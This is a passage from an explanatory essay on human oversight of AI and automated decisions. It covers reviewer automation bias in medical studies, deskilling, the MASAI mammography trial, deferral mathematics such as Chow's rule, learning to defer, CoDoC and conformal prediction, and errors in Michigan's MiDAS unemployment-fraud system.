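Some doctors now accept that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. Medical Economics describes an essay making this argument, published in JAMA in August 2026. This is a reasonable summary of past results, but it won't always hold. A reviewer whose ratio of c to s is high enough will improve even a very accurate system, especially if they review only the cases where the system is weakest, as happens in some breast-screening programmes. The argument is also only about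 accuracy, and there are other reasons to involve a doctor.

### Answering first

The most popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two other forms of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to request it.

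Taken together, the three forcing designs made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though people still sometimes did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The designs also helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking, so reviewers who most need the help may benefit least.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* further supports having people answer before they see the advice. Its two experiments were modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there see its assessment and then validate or modify it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. In the experiments, participants judged fictional defendants with advice from a supposed AI. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

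In the heart-sound study, however, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better. In the final block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Only 48 physicians were divided between the groups, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence against a large benefit.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American clinicians did better when they saw the analysis of a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own answers. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups scored higher than the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts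 that would affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first.

Nobody planted errors in that trial, and the AI averaged 87% by itself, so following its advice was usually right. A design that makes people follow an AI less will look harmful in such a test but helpful in one where the advice is mostly wrong. Both results can be correct, and a hospital needs to know how often its own system errs to tell which applies.

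The trial also showed a practical problem with having clinicians answer first. Their answers went into the same conversation as the case, although the AI was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The clinician's answers probably influenced the AI's list, so a clinician could mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent confirmation. Software can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answers.

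The results for the meals and the heart sounds may differ because people were better able to judge the meals on their own. Most people can look at a plate of food and form a sensible opinion about the bread. Someone who cannot classify a heart sound unaided gains nothing from writing down a guess and may then defend it. Answering before seeing the machine's advice is therefore a reasonable rule for reviewers who are competent without it. Among clinicians who followed the instructions in Everett's trial, answering first added about a minute and a half to a case that otherwise took ten and a half minutes.

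### Delays, warning lights, explanations and training

An imposed delay also takes time, and it gives the reviewer no new facts. To the extent that Buçinca's 30-second wait worked, it did so by giving people time to judge a photograph for themselves, without the machine's advice. There is little reason to expect the same from a delay before a score that the reviewer cannot check.

A design that added information was more successful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage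 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians a second source of information, because its colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families. It probably succeeded where answering first failed in the heart-sound study because it showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, instead of leaving them to work it out. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

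The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers by hand, so other models were unlikely to make the same mistakes. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light may then be green. The next trial should use mistakes that the model made itself.

Explanations have helped less than their advocates hoped. In Buçinca's experiment, the people who followed wrong suggestions most readily had been shown explanations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and Vaccaro's meta-analysis found no significant benefit from them. An explanation is useful if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a particular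 shadow on a scan, but a fluent paragraph of reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing.

The evidence on training is mixed. Physicians who took Qazi's 20-hour course were still susceptible to wrong advice. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Skitka tested several remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students. Students told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Neither the instruction to check nor the training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent.

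Two other measures in that experiment had no detectable effect: adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and adding a second crew member, who shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. Requiring two people to approve each decision may therefore not double an organisation's protection, particularly if both are busy and each expects the other to check.

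Neely suggests that any executive who relies on human oversight should plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. This test would have revealed the weakness in nearly every arrangement described here. The executive should also count the correct answers that reviewers overturn, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

### Loss of skill

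All of these remedies depend on reviewers who can do the work themselves. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation would erode this ability, and the most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI helps them by marking suspicious spots on the video. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors working without it.

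In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began to use AI for some examinations. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

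A fall of that size would matter to patients, but skill loss is only one possible cause. The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so the patients or the workload may have changed. The later examinations with AI support this suspicion, because doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of them, which is also below the earlier rate.

Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. That would be a problem of attention like the one Parasuraman and Manzey describe, and it might disappear after a few weeks without the AI, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Researchers could tell the two apart by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months,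 then testing them all unaided more than once.

There is firmer evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students who had only their books and notes, but did 17% worse than them on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely avoided this harm.

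Trainee radiologists are in a similar position to the schoolchildren learning algebra if software offers them a diagnosis for every scan, though the two groups are very different. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. If doctors are no better at noticing, a hospital can find out whether they have learned less only by testing them without the AI, as Sánchez recommends.

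## Breast screening and the mathematics of deferral

Reviewers do the most good on cases where they are likely to improve on the machine. If they can't check everything, the system needs a rule for choosing those cases. Breast screening is a good place to study such rules because radiologists are scarce, nearly all the scans are normal, and a large Swedish trial has measured what happens when software decides how many radiologists read each scan.

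### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, since a single reader misses some cancers. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one reader would be enough for most scans if software selected the ones that needed two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading.

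*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. If the software failed to produce a score, as happened for 306 of the first 39,996 women, the scan went to standard reading.

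A person therefore read every scan, and the software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. It controlled only how much human attention each scan received. The table covers the women in the AI group whose scans had a score at the time of the first safety analysis.

| Risk score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
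| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the scans contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They recalled 189 of the 490 women whose scans were flagged as highest risk and dismissed the other 301 flags. Of the women recalled, 136 had cancer.

Sánchez reports that in the full trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. But finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have harmed the patient. A more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening result and the next appointment. They tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds.

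*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just within that limit.

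The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference was 82 interval cancers against 93, which could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the difference as nonsignificant.

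The evidence that AI improved detection is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening with AI found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Radiologists might have found some of them then, at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm. How many fell into each group is unknown, because MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The first analysis gave some reason for concern, because the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. In the final analysis, however, AI improved sensitivity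 for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most scans. The AI group had both the choice of readers and the marks on the images, so the trial does not show how much each contributed to the benefit. The radiologists also knew the scores, which Lång and colleagues intended to make them less ready to recall women with low scores and more careful with high ones. This influence helps when the score is right, but the mammography experiment with planted errors showed how badly a wrong score can mislead readers. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software.

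### Chow's rule

In earlier studies, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in scans that scored 10, so those scans were a natural choice for a second reader. A more general method sets the cut-off by weighing the harm from mistakes against the effort of reviews. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces this line of work to papers the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

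Let p be the model's confidence in its answer, and assume for now that the model is well calibrated. A mistake costs L and declining to answer costs r. If the model answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is L(1 − p). It should decline when that is more than r:

L(1 − p) > r

or equivalently

p < 1 − r/L

If a mistake costs 100 and a review costs 5, the system should refer every case in which its confidence is below 95%. But this assumes that the review always gives the right answer. If the reviewer errs with probability h, referring a case costs r for the review plus an average of Lh for the reviewer's mistakes. The system should now refer when

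L(1 − p) > r + Lh

or equivalently

p < 1 − h − r/L

With a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 85%. At 80% confidence, the average loss is 20 if the system keeps the case and 15 if it refers the case, so it should refer it. At 90% confidence, the average loss from keeping the case falls to 10, so the system should decide alone.

Each percentage point of reviewer error lowers the threshold by a point.

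| Reviewer's error rate | Refer when confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 2% | 93% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% |
| 45% | 50% |

With only two possible answers, a model's confidence in the more likely one is never below 50%. A reviewer who errs 45% of the time should therefore receive no cases.

Overconfidence raises the threshold the system should use. If a model's stated confidence is always ten points too high, its answers at 95% are right 85% of the time, so the system should refer any case with a stated confidence below 95%. If its designers leave the threshold at 85%, it will keep cases with a stated confidence of 90%, where its answers are right only 80% of the time. The average loss on each of these cases is 20, instead of 15 for referral. Designers can correct this by comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy on past cases, as long as the same error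 persists in new ones.

Chow's rule in this form treats all mistakes alike, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. Let q be the probability that a scan shows cancer, M the cost of missing it, and m the share of cancers that the reader misses. Clearing the scan unread costs qM on average. Reading it costs r + qmM, if one ignores false alarms. Reading is therefore worthwhile when

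q(1 − m) > r/M

The left-hand side is the rate at which reading finds cancers, which was about 1 in 5,000 for MASAI's scores of 1 to 7. Reading those scans is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 5,000 times as bad as using a radiologist's time on one scan. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, each of the six cancers took about 100 hours to find. A health service might reasonably decide that those hours would save more lives elsewhere. It would also have to decide who is responsible for a cancer missed on a scan that no person read. Lång and colleagues mention the legal uncertainty as a reason to keep radiologists in charge.

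### Coverage and error

Researchers often study abstention without assigning penalties to errors or abstentions. In selective prediction, they describe a system by its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate.

In an invented example, a well-calibrated model reads 1,000 scans. It is 98% confident in 600 of its answers, 90% confident in 250 and 70% confident in 150. The table shows what happens if the scans the model doesn't decide go to a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, with the same costs as before.

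| Scans referred | Coverage | Error rate on answered scans | Mistakes, including the reviewer's | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.2% | 82 | 8,200 |
| The 150 at 70% confidence | 85% | 4.4% | 52 | 5,950 |
| The 400 at 90% or lower | 60% | 2.0% | 52 | 7,200 |
| All | 0% | None answered | 100 | 15,000 |

Cutting coverage from 85% to 60% more than halves the model's error rate but prevents no mistakes, because the reviewer is no better than the model on the extra 250 scans. A company that advertises a low error rate on the cases its system answers may have passed its mistakes to someone else. Chow's rule gives the cheapest policy, which is to refer only the scans below 85%.

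Raising the threshold can even make the error rate worse. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that accuracy on the answered cases never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. This requirement may not hold when circumstances change. Doku tested it on film ratings, using the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence. When the test data came from a later period than the training data, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. A large number of old ratings is a poor guide to what people want to watch now. Measures that took account of recent behaviour, or of disagreement between several models, did better but did not remove the problem.

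### Learning to defer

The reviewer's average error rate of 10% may hide large differences between cases. Suppose that half the scans are type A and half are type B, and that the model is right 80% of the time on both, with 80% confidence. The reviewer is right on 95% of type A and 65% of type B. Because the model's confidence is the same on both types, a confidence threshold refers either all the scans or none, and accuracy is 80% either way. A rule that refers type A to the reviewer and leaves type B to the model achieves 87.5%.

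Learning to defer is a method for finding such rules from data. Each training example consists of a case, the right answer and the expert's answer. The system learns a predictor, which answers cases, and a referral rule, which chooses who answers. In the version given by Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, the loss on each case is, in simplified form:

- if the system keeps the case, 1 if the predictor is wrong and 0 if it is right
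- if the system refers the case, 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right, plus a fee δ

Training adjusts the predictor and the referral rule together to minimize average loss. Setting δ to 0.05 gives the same relative losses as in the worked threshold, with a mistake counted as 1 instead of 100. But the system now estimates the expert's chance of error for each kind of case instead of using one average.

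Training the two parts together also lets the predictor specialise. If type A scans will go to the reviewer anyway, a small model can concentrate on type B. If that raises its accuracy on type B from 80% to 90%, the accuracy of the whole system rises from 87.5% to 92.5%. The benefit depends on the reviewer and the model making different mistakes, because a reviewer who struggles with the same scans as the model can add little.

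The loss jumps between 0 and 1, but training a neural network requires a quantity that changes smoothly, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute. Early substitutes did not always lead to the best referral rule, even with unlimited data. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated "refer" as one more label alongside the diagnoses and proved that their substitute leads to the best rule given enough data. In practice, if the expert is good and referral carries no penalty, the system may still refer too much and never learn to handle cases itself. Pugnana and colleagues found that adding a referral penalty during training reduced this problem in some of their models.

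### CoDoC

An early medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which a team mostly from Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), explains that hospitals often cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy, for regulatory or commercial reasons. CoDoC therefore leaves the software unchanged and learns only when to refer a case to a clinician.

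For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It uses these to estimate, for each score, whether the software or the clinicians are more likely to be right. It then refers new cases to clinicians at the scores where clinicians do better. A parameter sets the weight of missed cancers relative to false alarms.

To set its thresholds, CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases do not determine the result. The more obvious method is to try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that works best on past cases, but cancers are so rare that many pairs do equally well. Only 243 of the team's 12,169 cases for fitting the rule were cancers.

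The researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. When it referred cases to the usual two readers, with a third opinion if needed, it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66% compared with double reading for everyone and caught at least as many cancers. The researchers report 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the preprint, 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, imply a reduction closer to 20%.

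Referral did not always help. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial systems for reading chest X-rays. The researchers calculated that no rule based on the scores of the other two could have significantly improved the results. CoDoC receives the score but not the image, so it could not tell type A from type B in the earlier example if both had the same score.

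The study's main weakness is that it replayed old decisions. The English scans dated from 2012 to 2015, and the radiologists had read them without knowing that software would later choose which cases to send them. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. In MASAI, by contrast, radiologists worked with software while researchers measured the results. MASAI is therefore much stronger evidence about practice, although its software had a smaller role than it would under CoDoC, which would let software decide most cases alone.

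### Limited budgets, several experts and better questions

A hospital may have a fixed number of reviewing hours instead of a price per review. It might, for example, be able to review 50 of the day's 1,000 scans. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best choice is the scans where the expected improvement from review is greatest, which are not always those with the lowest model confidence. On one scan, the model may be 60% likely to be right and the radiologist 65%; on another, the figures may be 80% and 98%. The model's confidence is lower on the first scan, but review adds only 5 percentage points there, compared with 18 on the second. The proof covers a fixed share of cases over the long run and does not account for the queue that forms when many hard cases arrive at once.

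Pugnana and colleagues also question whether the machine should hand over the decision at all. In their example, a patient has one of four conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which. The machine has one fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the other from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the answer to two conditions, so each is right half the time. No referral rule can do better than 50%, because whoever decides lacks one of the facts. If the machine instead prompts the doctor for the missing fact, it is right every time.

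Results on real data were less dramatic. The researchers used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had assessed for four conditions. When the simulated expert gave the machine only an overall verdict of healthy or not, asking was no better than deferring. When the expert gave a probability for each condition, accuracy rose by up to about 5%. But the probabilities came from the proportion of physicians who had reported each condition, while the verdict simulated one physician's judgment, so part of the gain may have come from consulting more people. The machine and expert together outperformed each alone only when the machine asked about at least 95% of the images, which would save a hospital very little work.

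With several experts, the system must also choose among them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both the expert and any extra information to give that expert, minimising the expected cost of mistakes plus fees. Suppose that a mistake costs 100, a consultation costs 5 and retrieving a woman's earlier scans costs 2. The first radiologist errs 12% of the time without the earlier scans and 11% with them, while the second errs 15% without them and 6% with them. Without the scans, the expected cost is 17 for the first radiologist and 20 for the second. With them, it is 18 for the first and 13 for the second. The best choice is therefore to consult the second radiologist and provide the earlier scans, even though that radiologist errs more often than the first without them.

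Training a deferral system takes a lot of expert time. Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case, so five radiologists and 10,000 scans would mean 50,000 readings before the system saved any work. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that consults at most one expert per training case and concentrates on cases where the referral rules still under consideration disagree. It matched the accuracy of the standard method with fewer than 40% of the queries.

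### Conformal prediction

Many models are badly calibrated, but conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even when the model is poor. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of plausible answers that contains the correct one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%.

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
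3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With α as the acceptable rate of misses, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every answer for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.72, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28. If the model gives a scan 55% for normal, 12% for a benign lump and 33% for cancer, the set is "normal or cancer", and the scan should go to a radiologist.

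The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model's sets still contain the correct answer 90% of the time, but they are large and therefore less useful.

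Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use these sets to choose experts. If the set has one answer, the system accepts it, and if it has several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. A specialist might be better at telling a mole from a melanoma than the generalist with the best overall record. Experts are easy to add because nothing needs retraining. On photographs of skin lesions, the method needed 840 labelled images from each expert, compared with 8,000 for competing learning-to-defer methods, and it was more accurate with two of the three models tested. But the nine experts were simulated, with error rates that the researchers had set in advance.

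The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for women with cancer. In MASAI, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or in the following two years. A system that always answered "no cancer" would be right more than 99% of the time, so it would meet a 90% target while missing every cancer. To protect women with cancer, the hospital would have to set a target for cancer cases and run the procedure separately on past ones.

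The average miss rate can also be misleading when a system decides alone whenever the set has one answer. If there are only two possible answers, a set with both always includes the right one, so every miss comes from a set with one answer. If half the sets have one answer and the overall miss rate is 10%, the system is wrong on 20% of the cases it decides alone. A designer who wants those decisions to be 90% accurate has to measure their accuracy directly.

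The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the old ones, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to screen younger women. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by adjusting the threshold after every case. With a 10% target, each miss raises the threshold nine times as much as each success lowers it, so the threshold settles where about one case in ten is a miss. This method requires no assumptions about how cases change, but it does require the right answer soon after each decision, and in breast screening a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

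Noorani and colleagues also let the person go first. A doctor proposes a set of possible diagnoses, and the machine removes unlikely ones and adds others the doctor may have overlooked. It uses one threshold for the doctor's suggestions, to limit how often it removes a correct diagnosis, and another for its own, to ensure that it recovers a chosen share of the diagnoses the doctor missed. Both targets hold on average, as long as the doctor keeps proposing diagnoses in the same way.

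### Reviewers who change

Every referral rule in this section that estimates a reviewer's accuracy assumes that reviewers will perform as they did in the training data. This is the assumption that most often fails, because introducing the system changes the reviewers' work. The radiologists in CoDoC's data had read an ordinary mix of scans, nearly all of them normal, but under CoDoC they would see mostly difficult ones. In MASAI, screening found cancer in one in 14 of the scans that went to two readers, compared with one in 164 across the whole AI group. Such a change in the mix of scans might make radiologists more alert, more tired or quicker to recall patients.

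People also adapt to the machine. Noorani and colleagues expect doctors to adjust their suggestions once they know which patients the AI handles well. This may improve results, but it still invalidates estimates made before the doctors adapted. Other changes are harmful, such as growing reliance on the score and the loss of skill that may follow. Staff turnover alone can make a referral rule outdated.

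If reviewers err on 25% of referred cases instead of the 10% in the training data, the threshold in the worked example should be 70%, not 85%. A system still using 85% will refer a case at 80% confidence, at an average cost of 30, when it could have kept the case at a cost of 20. The extra reviews add mistakes that don't appear in the model's own accuracy figures.

MASAI largely avoided the problem by measuring radiologists while they used the system, but it covered only 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, at one Swedish centre. Lång and colleagues say that the results depend on how well those radiologists performed. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, and their radiologists may do better or worse. Each region could find out by tracking its own interval cancers, but each answer would take two years. A region could get an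 earlier warning by planting test cases, as Neely recommends. In screening, these would be old scans with known outcomes.

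## Benefit decisions and the legal right to human review

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency could accuse people of fraud, fine them and start collecting the money before anyone at the agency had looked at the case. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, software decided how many radiologists read a scan, but at least one always did.

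People who want a legal right to human review now often cite the system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). According to press accounts, about 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a worker was involved. European law already contains such a right. Michigan's records are a useful test of it because they include the outcomes of thousands of cases that people handled.

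### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS applied "logic trees", if-then rules that the agency had written, and used no machine learning. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had accused.

1. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and flagged any discrepancy.
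2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded a finding that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was not deliberate.
4. It sent out notices of the finding. Unless the claimant appealed within 30 days, it then demanded repayment, a penalty and interest.
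5. If the claimant did not pay, it intercepted their tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took money from their wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS's programming could not establish. Before deciding, the system paused for a response from the accused, and if none came, it defaulted to a finding of guilt.

Some of the discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week, so the agency spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks. In a hypothetical case, someone earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Spreading the $6,000 over 13 weeks gives about $462 a week, so the person appears to have seven weeks of unreported income. According to the agency, one claimant in the lawsuit had earned $733.45 every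 week from early April to late June 2014.

Missing records caused other errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes files that the agency lost or corrupted when it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also could not read documents that claimants faxed. The agency denied one landscaping worker benefits because the worker had reported quitting a job. MiDAS then issued a fraud finding against the worker, apparently without access to that report.

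The agency's staff had once helped limit fraud findings. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered it too punitive. CSG wanted MiDAS to recommend decisions and examiners to review them, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. This would have kept human review but made it easier for examiners to accept the computer's recommendations than to correct them.

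### What the accused were told

In one example from an earlier opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, claimants had to answer yes or no when asked whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. The questionnaire did not give the facts behind the suspicion, and it no longer warned that not responding would lead to a fraud finding. CSG had recommended making both the facts and the warning clearer.

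After the finding, claimants received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid, but not its reasons for thinking the claimant had lied. They also left out that people with a good reason could appeal late.

Many of the accused had stopped drawing benefits long before, so they had little reason to check their agency accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first claimant named in the lawsuit, received benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire on her online account in May 2014 and found that she had committed fraud in May 2015. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount. She had agreed to electronic notices and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, so the failure was not entirely the agency's. But treating an unread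 email as proof of intent will often lead to mistaken findings of fraud.

### Checking the 93% and the 44%

The 93% figure comes from a partial review. When Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it, the state had re-examined only some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

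The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review of fraud determinations in August 2017. Its announcement, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), contains the figures that should be compared. The interim figure for May comes from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

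| Stage of the review | How the agency had decided the cases | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, partial | By computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | With some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% is therefore right, but it should be compared with 85%. If the cases in the 2016 review are all among the final 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest, so the early batch was not typical. The agency's director, Dale (2023), was still giving the earlier figure of 93% as the error rate six years after the full review.

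The difference between the 85% and 44% error rates does not reliably measure the effect of adding a person, because nobody assigned cases to the computer or to investigators at random. The cases that MiDAS referred may have had more evidence and been more likely to involve fraud from the start. They may also have been harder, in which case the investigators did better than the figures suggest.

The two groups are also poorly defined. In the lawsuit, an agency witness testified that an examiner had decided one claimant's case, but the computer's log labeled changes made within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. as "batch", meaning automatic processing. In other cases, a worker opened the file and the computer closed it. The agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May 2017 but only 22,589 referred to an investigator in August, even though the total under review had grown.

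A reversal also does not mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, and it was applying different rules. In 72% of the reversals reported in May, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not.

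The review left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals. A proper comparison would randomly assign flagged cases to either the computer or an investigator, then have independent reviewers judge every result without knowing which one produced it.

The figures reflect less well on the investigators, because the agency later withdrew about 9,900 fraud findings in which they had been involved. This is unsurprising, since the court found that staff who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the computer. If the rules required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered, a conscientious worker who followed them would make the same mistake as the computer.

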